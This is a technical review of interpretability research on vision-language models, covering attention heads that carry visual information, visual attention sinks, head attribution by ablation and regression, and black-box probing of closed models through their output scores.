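Reversing 16 heads removed 82 to 90% of the targeted words, while the caption score stayed above 80% of the original. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Amplifying 32 heads increased the number of targeted words by at least 61%. Heads chosen with the logit lens had much weaker effects, and this comparison is better evidence for Head Pursuit than the classification results are.

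The colour heads seem to control whether the model mentions a colour, but it is less clear whether they carry information about which colour it is. When the researchers amplified the quantity heads, "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". The model added a number for the dogs but also changed the number of people from two to three. Patching the colour heads between a picture of a red kettle and one of a blue kettle would test whether they carry the colour itself.

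It is also unclear where the effect arises. The researchers selected heads by their outputs at image patches but reversed them at every position, including those where the model produces the caption. They suggest that future work intervene only at image patches.

LLaVA-NeXT-13B behaved like the 7B version, but the method needs more care with other models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 8 heads cut the number of colour words to 0.33 times normal, but with 32 heads reversed it was 1.06 times normal. Reversing random sets of 32 heads cut it to 0.27, apparently by ruining the captions, whose score fell to 0.25. Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have fewer heads, so 32 is a larger share of the total.

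Basile and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a linear structure that head outputs may not have, and that an incomplete or noisy word list can select the wrong heads. With Gemma, they had to limit the sentiment list to single-token words, because the algorithm otherwise picked heads that produce individual letters.

### Heads that point to the right picture

A head can be described in words only if its output resembles words. A head may also pass on information with no simple name, such as which of several photographs a question is about. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

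The researchers gave the models five or six COCO photographs separated by unrelated passages of text and asked, for example, which caption describes the image that contains a zebra. Only one photograph contained a zebra, but all four captions mentioned zebras. At the last mention of "zebra", the researchers added up each head's attention to each photograph, using attention weights recalculated approximately from the queries and keys. A head scored a hit if it attended most to the photograph with the zebra.

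The best head in each model was right in 86.6 to 92.2% of cases, while the median head was close to chance (18.3%). The researchers call the high-scoring heads pointer heads. Head 10 of layer 21 ranked first in all four models, even though the two model sizes use different language models. This would be unlikely if the language models were unrelated, so they probably share part of their training history.

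The same head also worked on Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" It found the right photograph out of ten in 78.7 to 83.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% for CLIP, 64.9% for SigLIP and 75.1% for a specialised retrieval model built on Qwen3-VL. The comparison favours the head somewhat, because the head uses individual patches and the context of the question, while the other systems compare one vector per picture with a short text.

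The models answered only 66 to 68% of these yes/no questions correctly. They would get the same score by answering about a third of the questions correctly and guessing at random on the rest. They also had to find the bottle, so the gap may not come from choosing the wrong photograph. But the models seem to contain better information about which photograph matters than their answers suggest.

### Training a retriever on a head's output

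Visual retrieval heads, like pointer heads, are selected by attention alone. To examine what heads pass on, Park, Yu and colleagues trained a small retriever for every head. One linear layer maps the head's output o, taken at the last mention of "zebra", to 256 numbers. Another does the same for a picture's vector e, which is the average of its visual tokens as they enter the language model. The picture's score is the cosine similarity between the two:

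score = cos( F o, G e )

Training adjusts the matrices F and G so that the right picture scores higher than others, while the model stays unchanged. The researchers then tested whether the right picture ranked first among 1,200 candidates. It did in 47 to 60% of cases for the best heads and 8 to 10% for the median head, compared with less than 0.1% by chance. They call the high-scoring heads "writer heads".

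The two lists shared only 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads, though that is well above the nine or so expected if the rankings were unrelated. Random variation in training explains little of the difference, since retraining the retrievers gave 93 to 96 of the same top 100. Three other models showed a similar overlap of 31 to 46 heads.

Writer heads outside the pointer top 100 still attend to the right photograph two to four times as much as random heads from the same layers. When the researchers rebuilt these heads' outputs from the right photograph's tokens alone, the retriever worked about as well as before. So these heads take information from the right photograph, but they are less reliable than the best pointers at giving it more attention than the other photographs.

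The retriever is a trained probe, so the label "writer head" means only that a linear map can recover certain information from the head's output. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

### Which of these heads the model depends on

Park, Yu and colleagues divided the heads into those in both top-100 lists, those only in the pointer list and those only in the writer list. They then zeroed the outputs of 5 to 30 heads in one group, from the first mention of the object that identifies the picture to the end of the prompt. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on Visual Haystacks fell most consistently when they removed heads that were in both lists. Removing pointer-only heads had a weaker and less regular effect, and removing writer-only heads had about as little effect as removing random ones.

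They repeated the experiment on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between its accuracy in this experiment and its accuracy with the same number of random heads removed. Its normal accuracy was 76.1% with two pictures and 63.7% with ten.

| Pictures | Heads removed | In both lists | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
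| 2 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

A probe can decode the information from writer-only heads, but the model hardly seems to need it, at least in this task. Other heads may also have made up for the missing ones.

The random heads are again a weak control, because there were only three sets and they were drawn from the whole network, while most pointer heads are in layers 18 to 27. The pointer-only heads are a better comparison, but in InternVL3.5-8B, when there were at least five pictures, removing 25 or more of them did at least as much damage as removing heads from both lists.

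The heads in both lists also tend to be better pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first ten the researchers removed had an average pointer rank of 7, compared with 16 for the first ten pointer-only heads. Part of the larger effect of removing heads in both lists could therefore come from their more accurate pointing rather than from what they write. This seems less likely in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the averages were closer (9 and 12) and removing pointer-only heads still had little effect. Comparing heads with equal pointer scores but different writer scores would separate the two explanations.

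## Why do attention maps and single-head tests mislead?

When LLaVA-1.5-7B answers a question about a kettle in an image, its attention map may be bright on a blank stretch of wall as well as on the kettle, even though the wall probably doesn't matter to the answer. Some attention heads probably do matter, but ablating any one head will usually leave the answer unchanged.

### Visual tokens that draw attention whatever the text

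In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also found the localization heads, studied the bright patches that are unrelated to the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these patches stay in the same places in a picture whether the text token is "knife" or "cup". Text models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, such as the start-of-sequence marker and some punctuation. These sinks draw a lot of attention but add little to the residual stream. Kang and colleagues call the image version visual sink tokens.

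A visual sink token has a few extreme values in its hidden state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096. The marker that begins the sequence has extreme values in the same two dimensions, and so do the sinks of Llama 2, the text model that LLaVA's language model comes from. The model therefore seems to have inherited the pattern from text. Other models have extreme values in different dimensions, such as 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

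To identify these tokens, Kang and colleagues compare the larger of the two values with the root mean square of the whole state x:

sink value = max( |x[1415]|, |x[2533]| ) / √( average of x[d]² over all d )

They count a token as a sink if this ratio is at least 20. The ratio would be 1 if all 4,096 numbers had the same size, and 64 if only one were nonzero. At a ratio of 20, a single number accounts for 400/4,096 of the sum of squares, or about 10%.

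The extreme values in visual sink tokens appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer. These tokens are hard to recognise by location. In Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of visual sink tokens were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all visual tokens.

### Masking the sinks

When Kang and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the visual sink tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B did about as well on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. Although the sinks received large attention weights, the vectors they added to the text positions were much shorter than those from other visual tokens.

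As a control, Kang and colleagues masked the same number of random visual tokens, and performance dropped significantly. This is surprising, because Neo and colleagues had replaced 250 random visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 without making any yes/no answers wrong. Kang and colleagues mention two weaknesses of their test that may be relevant. Setting attention weights to zero can push the model outside its normal range, and they drew new random tokens in every layer, whereas sinks mostly stay in the same positions. The main result doesn't depend on the control, since masking the sinks did little harm.

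### Giving the sinks' attention to other patches

Kang and colleagues then tried to put the attention to better use. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, needs no training and has two steps.

The first step selects heads that attend to image content. A head must give at least 0.2 of its attention to visual tokens, and a large enough share of that must go to tokens that are not sinks. The required share is 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for hallucination tests and 0.9 for tests that depend on fine visual differences.

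The second step takes 60% of the attention that these heads give to sinks and distributes it among the other visual tokens, in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose a head gives 0.50 to the marker that begins the sequence, 0.05 to a visual sink, 0.20 to the kettle, 0.10 to the stove and 0.15 to the question. The visual tokens get 0.35 in total, of which 0.30 (86%) goes to the kettle and the stove, so the head qualifies. The method takes 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 from the two sinks, which raises the kettle's weight to 0.42 and the stove's to 0.21.

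All six models tested improved on every benchmark. The table shows results for three of the models. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMVP uses pairs of pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE (accuracy) | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
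| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

Most gains are small, and they may be slightly inflated because the researchers tuned the settings on 10% of the questions from some of the same benchmarks. The choice of heads is essential, because when they redistributed attention in all heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on POPE.

These gains could come simply from making selected heads attend more to the image, so they don't show that visual sinks had been distracting the model. The method also takes attention from sinks in the text, and in the example above, 0.30 of the 0.33 comes from the marker that begins the sequence.

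### Sinks in the image encoder are different tokens

Image encoders also have sinks, which are patches with unusually long vectors. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B these are different tokens from the language model's sinks. They identified encoder sinks by a vector length above 75 in CLIP's last layer, and language-model sinks by Kang and colleagues' ratio. The language model made little use of the encoder sinks.

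Fan and colleagues also removed both groups of sinks, separately and together, before the language model processed the picture. The average score over four types of task was 52.7 with all tokens, 52.7 without the language-model sinks, 52.8 without the encoder sinks, and 52.8 without either. The attention that had gone to the language-model sinks moved to sinks in the system prompt.

The language-model sinks form in the second layer, where the feed-forward network turns their states to point in almost the same direction as the state of the beginning-of-sequence token. The projector's output seems to determine which tokens become sinks, because their vectors are already very similar across images at the language model's input (cosine similarity above 0.95).

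Researchers disagree about whether encoder sinks are useful. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that sinks passed from the encoder to the language model are crucial. Fan and colleagues consider them redundant, partly because the average encoder sink was nearly the same across 1,000 pictures, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging can hide differences between tokens, and small differences between long vectors can still carry information. The removal experiment is more convincing, and its result is consistent with Neo and colleagues' finding that replacing tokens with unusually long vectors did little harm. Some tasks may still need these tokens, since an average over many benchmarks could hide a loss on a few kinds of question.

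### Why an image token becomes a sink

The ratio test identifies sinks but doesn't explain why they draw attention. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, trace the cause to their keys. The key of the main text sink points in a direction that gives it a high attention score with almost any query. If an image token's key points the same way, it will also score highly whatever the question. To measure this, the researchers subtract the average image key from both keys and take the cosine similarity:

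alignment = cos( k_image − k_average, k_text sink − k_average )

They studied ten models on V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. They defined a visual sink as a token outside the relevant object that gets at least 100 times the average image token's attention. Alignment separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models that had strong sinks (ROC-AUC of at least 0.99).

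Editing the keys showed that the alignment causes the attention. In the four of these models with ordinary full attention, removing the shared direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of attention within the image to zero. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their combined share to 91–97%, while random keys of the same length raised it to 9% at most.

The researchers then removed the visual sinks throughout each model and recorded whether the most-attended patch was on the relevant object. The table's second column shows the share of attention within the image that sinks held before removal, in the layer where they were strongest.

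| Model | Sinks' share | Top patch on the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

The maps changed a great deal, but the answers hardly changed. The freed attention went back to the text sink, and the object got no more attention than before. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't improve. This result seems to conflict with the gains from Visual Attention Redistribution, but that method also takes attention from text sinks and changes only selected heads, and the two studies used different models and benchmarks.

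### Models in which the usual account of sinks fails

Three of the ten models had few or weak sinks. In InternVL3-8B, sinks held only 2% of the attention within the image, compared with 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models share an image encoder but have different language models, which suggests that the language model largely determines whether a model has visual sinks. Model size also matters, since Qwen3-VL-2B's sinks held only 12%.

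The three Gemma-4 models have strong sinks that work differently. Most of their layers let a token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so the question often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. When the picture was shrunk until the whole prompt fitted within that range, a third to half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text.

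Gemma-4's sinks also add vectors of ordinary size to the text positions, and editing their keys noticeably changed the model's output. The length of the hidden state, which the researchers used as the sign of extreme values, doesn't reliably identify the sinks either. Its ROC-AUC for Gemma-4-E2B was 0.25, worse than guessing. Before discarding sinks from a map, it's therefore worth checking that they have little effect on that model's output.

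### Getting a more reliable map

The choice of layer can matter as much as removing sinks. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in early and final layers, attention concentrates on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while in middle layers it still varies with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B agree. In layer 30 of 36, where the sinks are strongest, the most-attended patch was never on the relevant object. In the best layer it was on the object for 80% of pictures, even though the object covered less than half a percent of the image.

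Sinks cause errors in software that uses the map. Zhang and colleagues had a model zoom in on the most-attended region when it became uncertain during its reasoning. With the original map, Qwen3-VL-8B's crop missed the object in 78% of cases, compared with 10% after removing the sinks. Across the seven models and four benchmarks used to compare the two maps, zooming in raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

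Attention maps can also be hard to obtain, because fast attention software doesn't keep the weights. Slower software can store them, but the memory needed grows with the square of the sequence length. InternVL3-8B has 784 heads, so the weights for a sequence of 3,500 tokens take 784 × 3,500² × 2 bytes, or about 19 GB. This accounts for nearly all the extra memory that Park and colleagues measured with a large picture.

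They therefore recomputed only the rows they needed. One position's weights in all 784 heads take about 5 MB, and computing them requires only that position's queries and the keys of the tokens it can attend to. This also cut the time per picture from 4.9 to 2.3 seconds. With 256 visual tokens, the two approaches used almost the same memory, so memory is a minor obstacle for LLaVA-1.5 but a serious one for newer models that split a picture into thousands of tokens.

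### Two heads that can each do the job

Even a better attention map shows only where heads attend. Ablation tests whether the heads matter, but ablating one head at a time can miss their importance when several heads perform the same function.

Suppose heads A and B both copy the kettle's colour to the answer. Ablating either one alone lowers performance from 1 to 0.95, so a researcher who tests them separately might dismiss both, even though ablating them together reduces performance to 0.

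One remedy is to test every combination and fit a linear formula, with a = 1 if head A works and 0 if it doesn't, and b defined in the same way for head B. The best fit is

predicted performance = 0.225 + 0.5a + 0.5b

| Working heads | Performance | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.225 | −0.225 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.725 | +0.225 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.725 | +0.225 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

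The fit gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, a much better guide to its importance than 5%. It explains 71% of the variance in performance (R² = 0.71). The residuals (performance minus prediction) show that a second head adds far less than the first, which the fit misses. With an ab term added, the fit becomes 0.95a + 0.95b − 0.9ab, which gives all four values exactly.

### Head attribution

A model with 1,024 heads has too many combinations of heads to test them all, but a random sample may be enough. Kim and colleagues call this approach head attribution and used it on ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and used 200 COCO pictures for which the answer was correct.

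Ablating a head meant replacing its keys and values for the image with averages over 100 other pictures. The head could still process text but got no information specific to the picture. The score was the logit of the correct word minus the average logit, scaled to be 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none.

They first tried ablating one head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They then did the following for each picture:

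1. Ablate a random 75% of the heads, run the model and record the logit. Repeat this 10,000 times with different random sets.
2. Use 80% of the runs to fit a linear regression, predicted logit = c + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, where xᵢ is 1 if head i was intact and 0 if it was ablated. The coefficient θᵢ is the head's estimated contribution.
3. Test the predictions on the remaining runs.

The average R² on these test runs was 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranged from 0.77 for InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 for InternVL2.5-1B. The method needs a lot of compute, about 0.81 GPU hours per picture for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or some 160 hours for all 200.

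But R² can be high even when the heads don't contribute independently. In the two-head example, if each head has a 75% chance of being ablated in any run, R² rises from 0.71 to 0.87, although the two heads remain almost completely interchangeable. It rises because few runs now include both heads, so the fit is seldom tested on the case where they overlap.

The coefficients also depend on how many heads are ablated. With a 25% chance of ablation, each of the two heads would get a coefficient of 0.275, and with a 75% chance, 0.725. Kim and colleagues' coefficients therefore describe what a head contributes when most other heads are unavailable. They are useful for finding heads that can do the job, but they don't predict the effect of ablating one head in an otherwise intact model.

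### How many heads are enough, and how many are involved?

Kim and colleagues checked the coefficients in two ways. They ablated every head, then restored heads in order of their coefficients until the logit exceeded 0.8. They also started with an intact model and ablated heads in the same order until the logit fell below 0.2. In both tests, head attribution needed fewer heads than rankings based on attention to the image or on single ablations.

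Bringing the logit below 0.2 required removing many more heads than were needed to restore it to 0.8. If the heads' contributions simply added up, these numbers would be the same, because removing heads that supply 80% of the logit would leave 20%. The gap is good evidence that the remaining heads can partly replace the missing ones. In the two-head example, one head is enough to restore performance to 0.95, but bringing it below 0.2 requires removing both.

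The gap grew with model size, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models have more redundancy. But larger models usually have more heads, so comparing the share of heads would be more informative than comparing the number.

Some heads mattered for nearly every picture and others only for certain objects. Similar heads tended to matter for pictures of similar objects, even when the objects differed in size and position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients also changed little when the researchers reworded the question, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 for each of nine alternative wordings.

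### Attention is a poor guide to heads and a fair guide to patches

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its total attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, for example, many heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer.

Attention can still help to find important heads. Their measure was crude because it counted attention to any visual token, including sinks, and averaged over all text positions, although only a few of those positions turned out to matter. Park and colleagues' scores, which count only attention from the answer to the relevant object, do find important heads.

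The positions that mattered were in the label "ASSISTANT:" at the end of the prompt, which LLaVA-1.5-7B splits into five tokens. When Kim and colleagues kept only the most important heads and let just three of these tokens receive information from the image, the model retained 97.7% of the logit that those heads had produced. The other nine models retained between 82% and 99% with the equivalent positions.

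Blocking information from the image to the words of the question had little effect. Kim and colleagues infer that the meaning of the question first moves to the label, where attention heads then retrieve the relevant information from the image. This agrees with the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects. It may also explain why LLaVA-1.5 kept most of its performance when Neo and colleagues stopped only the last position from attending to the object, since the rest of the label could still receive the information. But Kim and colleagues had ablated the less important heads, so their experiment can't rule out a backup route through the question in the full model.

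They then applied the same regression to patches instead of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a patch's coefficient correlated at 0.70 with the attention the patch received. The model relied on only some of the object's patches, along with a few in the background, and many patches with high attention were unimportant. An ordinary attention map would probably correlate less strongly, because the researchers had weighted each head and text position by its measured importance before adding up the attention.

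### Redundancy, self-repair and superposition

When ablating one head has little effect, the cause may be redundancy, meaning that several heads always supply the same information. In the example, both heads copy the colour on every run, and the second copy adds little.

Another possible cause is self-repair, in which other parts of the model change their output after an ablation. Head B might normally do nothing and copy the colour only when A hasn't. Some of the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found in text models worked this way. To distinguish self-repair from redundancy, a researcher can ablate A while holding B's output at its original value. Performance will now drop sharply if B was compensating for A, but still by only 5% if the two heads are redundant.

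Kim and colleagues also relate their results to attention head superposition, in which a model spreads one function over several heads, each of which may also take part in other functions. Superposition can produce small effects without compensation. If 20 heads each supply a twentieth of the answer's logit, ablating any one of them lowers the logit by 5%, and the 20 separate losses add up to the whole logit. With two redundant heads, the separate losses add up to only 10%. The finding that single heads rarely account for more than 5% is therefore compatible with all three explanations, and the evidence for compensation comes mainly from the difference between the two numbers of heads.

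Superposition also makes a head harder to describe. A list of colour words, for example, may describe only one of several things the head does.

### Why masking 20 heads can destroy localisation

Park and colleagues nearly eliminated some models' ability to locate objects by masking 20 visual retrieval heads, but their results for smaller sets show that single heads mattered little, as Kim and colleagues also found. The table gives the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO.

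| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 85.1% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 83.5% | 90.4% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 84.1% | 50.7% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 33.4% | 12.4% | 64.5% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 20.4% | 8.8% | 32.1% |

Masking the top-ranked head never lowered performance by more than 1.1 percentage points, so a researcher who tested heads only one at a time could have concluded that none of them was important for locating objects. But a small group of heads can account for most of a model's ability to locate objects even if no single head is indispensable. The two studies therefore agree more than their main findings suggest.

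The box scoring probably exaggerates the sudden falls, which look like redundancy running out. Each box counts as correct or wrong, so a gradual loss of precision can appear as a sudden loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues' logit, by contrast, changes smoothly. Park and colleagues also set each head's whole output to zero, which removes what the head does with text as well as what it takes from the image.

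The tasks also differ. To draw a box around "the man on the left", a model has to pick out one of several similar objects and find its edges. Naming the main object in a photograph requires neither, and almost any head that reads a few of the right patches could supply the name. It would make sense for a few specialised heads to handle box-drawing and for many heads to share naming.

Questions about the attributes of a particular object are an intermediate case, because the model has to find the object but not outline it. On multiple-choice questions of this kind, masking the same 20 heads lowered accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points in the four models, much less than for boxes. Guessing may explain part of this difference, since a guess is often the right option but almost never the right box.

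A direct comparison would use the same model and the same ablation method for both tasks. If removing the image information from the 20 visual retrieval heads ruined the boxes but left the logit of the main object's name almost unchanged, the difference between the tasks would explain most of the disagreement. If the logit also fell sharply, naming would also depend on a small group of heads, which Kim and colleagues' single-head ablations would have missed because these heads can compensate for one another.

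## What can outsiders learn about a model whose weights are closed?

All the experiments on attention heads required access to a model's internals, which the developers of the strongest models don't give to the public. On Epoch AI's aggregate measure of capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On that scale, the open models were 8 points behind on average, about as far as GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5.

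*How far behind are open models?* used data from 17 benchmarks and found that open models trail closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't see. Open models may therefore resemble closed ones less than their public scores suggest.

The models in studies of lenses and heads are even further behind, since most have between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Two exceptions are InternVL2-76B and GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion, but GLM-5.2 was a text model to which researchers attached an image encoder themselves. To learn how a leading closed model recognises a kettle, outsiders therefore have to rely on its outputs and on the internals of other, mostly much smaller models.

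### What commercial interfaces return

Customers use a closed model through a programming interface. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts text and images and returns text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the extra data that customers can request, which includes the log-probabilities of output tokens and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning but no hidden states or attention weights.

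Even the probabilities are often unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers not to request them unless reasoning is turned off. Customers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return no probabilities. According to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn reasoning off, so they presumably don't return probabilities either.

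Google has moved in the same direction. In July 2025 it introduced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, with up to 20 alternatives for each token (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later got error messages when they requested probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). When a developer asked about this on Google's forum, the answer was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intentional (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The exchange doesn't cover Gemini 4. Anthropic launched its Messages interface for Claude without token probabilities.

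These interfaces rule out nearly every method covered so far, because those methods need hidden states, attention weights or control over the computation.

Some interfaces offer summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI provides them for some models but doesn't reveal the raw reasoning, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes similar summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A summary can show which parts of a picture the model mentioned before answering, but it is generated text, not a measurement of the model's internal state. If the model guessed a kettle's colour without using the picture, the summary might still describe a red kettle on the stove.

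### Changing the picture and comparing the answers

An outsider can still change the input and compare the model's answers. If covering a kettle in an image changes the answer and covering an equally large area of wall doesn't, the answer probably depends on the kettle's pixels. Such tests can take many queries.

Covering the cells of a 7-by-7 grid one at a time takes 50 queries per question, including one for the original picture. Covering only one cell at a time can miss evidence that appears in several cells. RISE, which covers random parts of a picture, tests many combinations but needs more queries. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who designed it, used 4,000 masks per picture for one image network and 8,000 for another.

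These figures assume that each query returns a probability. If it returns only text, the researcher has to repeat each query to estimate how often each answer comes up. Detecting a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.60 takes about 29 answers per picture, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance and 80% power). Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 680, or 34,000 queries for the whole grid.

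A fall in probability can also be hard to interpret. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, with about 1,000 pairs of a COCO photograph and an object in it. They asked the model whether the object was in the picture, and added noise or blur to either the whole picture or only the box around the object. With three kinds of distortion at six strengths each, the experiment needs about 37,000 queries. The table gives the average probability of "yes", always the right answer, with distortion strengths on a scale from 0 to 999.

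| Distortion | Area | None | Strength 400 | Strength 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Whole picture | 0.837 | 0.642 | 0.085 |
| Gaussian noise | Object only | 0.837 | 0.574 | 0.347 |
| Glass blur | Whole picture | 0.837 | 0.608 | 0.476 |
| Glass blur | Object only | 0.837 | 0.542 | 0.443 |

The probability of "yes" was 0.347 when strong Gaussian noise covered only the object, compared with 0.085 when it covered the whole image. The researchers attribute the difference to context, since a model can guess that a table probably has a chair beside it. The 0.347 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the object the model could still see.

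At strength 400, distorting the whole picture did less damage than distorting the object alone, even though it distorts the object too. A noisy rectangle in a sharp photograph may look like some other object, or the model may treat clear surroundings with no recognisable object as good evidence that the object is absent. In either case, part of the damage from distorting the object alone comes from how the researcher altered the picture rather than from the loss of evidence.

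Damage to an image can also bias the answers to yes/no questions. As Fedzechkina and colleagues distorted computer-generated scenes more strongly, the models answered "no" more often. At high strengths, their accuracy on objects that were present fell towards zero, rather than towards the 50% expected from guessing. If a researcher covers a region and the model answers "no", the cause may therefore be the damage to the picture rather than the loss of what the region showed.

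Replacing the red kettle with a blue one avoids much of this. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the model must have used something that differs between the pictures, and neither picture contains an unnatural patch. Golovanevsky and colleagues preferred pairs of pictures to noise for the same reason when patching internal states. However, the comparison tests the model as a whole, so it can't show whether the colour reached the answer directly or through the question, or which heads carried it.

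### How much of a picture survives in the output scores?

When an interface returns scores, they can reveal more than the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured how much more in three open models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B). They used 2,400 scenes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures, and made distorted copies of each one. Each scene contains 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders that differ in colour, size and material.

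They asked questions such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" and requested a one-word reply. They then trained small nonlinear networks to predict facts about the picture from one of three sources, all taken at the position where the model produces its answer:

- **Hidden state:** the full vector after one layer, using whichever layer worked best.
- **Tuned-lens trajectory:** the scores of "yes" and "no" after every layer, obtained by correcting each hidden state before decoding it.
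- **Final logits:** the model's actual output scores for a limited number of tokens.

No scene appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B. (For the background, the probe had to say for each colour whether any other object had it.)

| Source | Type of distortion | Object's colour | Object's material | Object's size | Background colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
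| Guessing | 33% | 12% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hidden state | 100% | 83% | 83% | 89% | 69% |
| Tuned-lens trajectory | 100% | 65% | 73% | 84% | 64% |
| Top 2 final logits | 55% | 16% | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| Final logits for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 86% | 46% | 57% | 68% | 53% |
| Final logits, one per layer | 94% | 84% | 62% | 76% | 64% |
| Final logits, two per layer | 97% | 84% | 69% | 78% | 65% |

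The scores of "yes" and "no" alone reveal something about image quality but almost nothing about the object. With as many logits as the model has layers, about 30 to 40, the object's colour becomes as easy to predict as it is from the hidden state. The trajectory contains two numbers per layer, so the fairest comparison is with the last row, which contains the same number. Those final logits reveal about as much as the trajectory, and an interface could return them, whereas computing the trajectory requires the model's weights. The other two models gave similar results.

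Accuracy got worse again with longer lists. With 15 logits per layer, the probes for colour, material and size were at or near chance in all three models. The longer lists include the shorter ones, so they can't contain less information. The probes must have failed to learn from so many inputs, and Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that a larger dataset might help. The best number of logits, which they put at around 60, therefore probably depends on the probe and the amount of data.

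Some of the information may also come from the question rather than the picture. Every question named the object's shape, so the probes' 93 to 97% accuracy at predicting shape from one logit per layer is little evidence that the logits carry information from the picture. The wording also reveals something about the background, because each question used the shortest description that fitted only one object. "Yellow sphere" implies that the scene contains another sphere, since "sphere" would otherwise have been enough. Training a probe on the questions alone would show how much it could predict without the picture.

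The result for the type of distortion doesn't have this problem, because the questions never mentioned it. The researchers also looked separately at attributes that a question left out, such as the size of the yellow sphere. The probes predicted these less accurately than attributes the question mentioned, but their accuracy was still high with half as many logits as the model has layers. This is the best evidence that the logits contain facts about the picture that the answer doesn't need.

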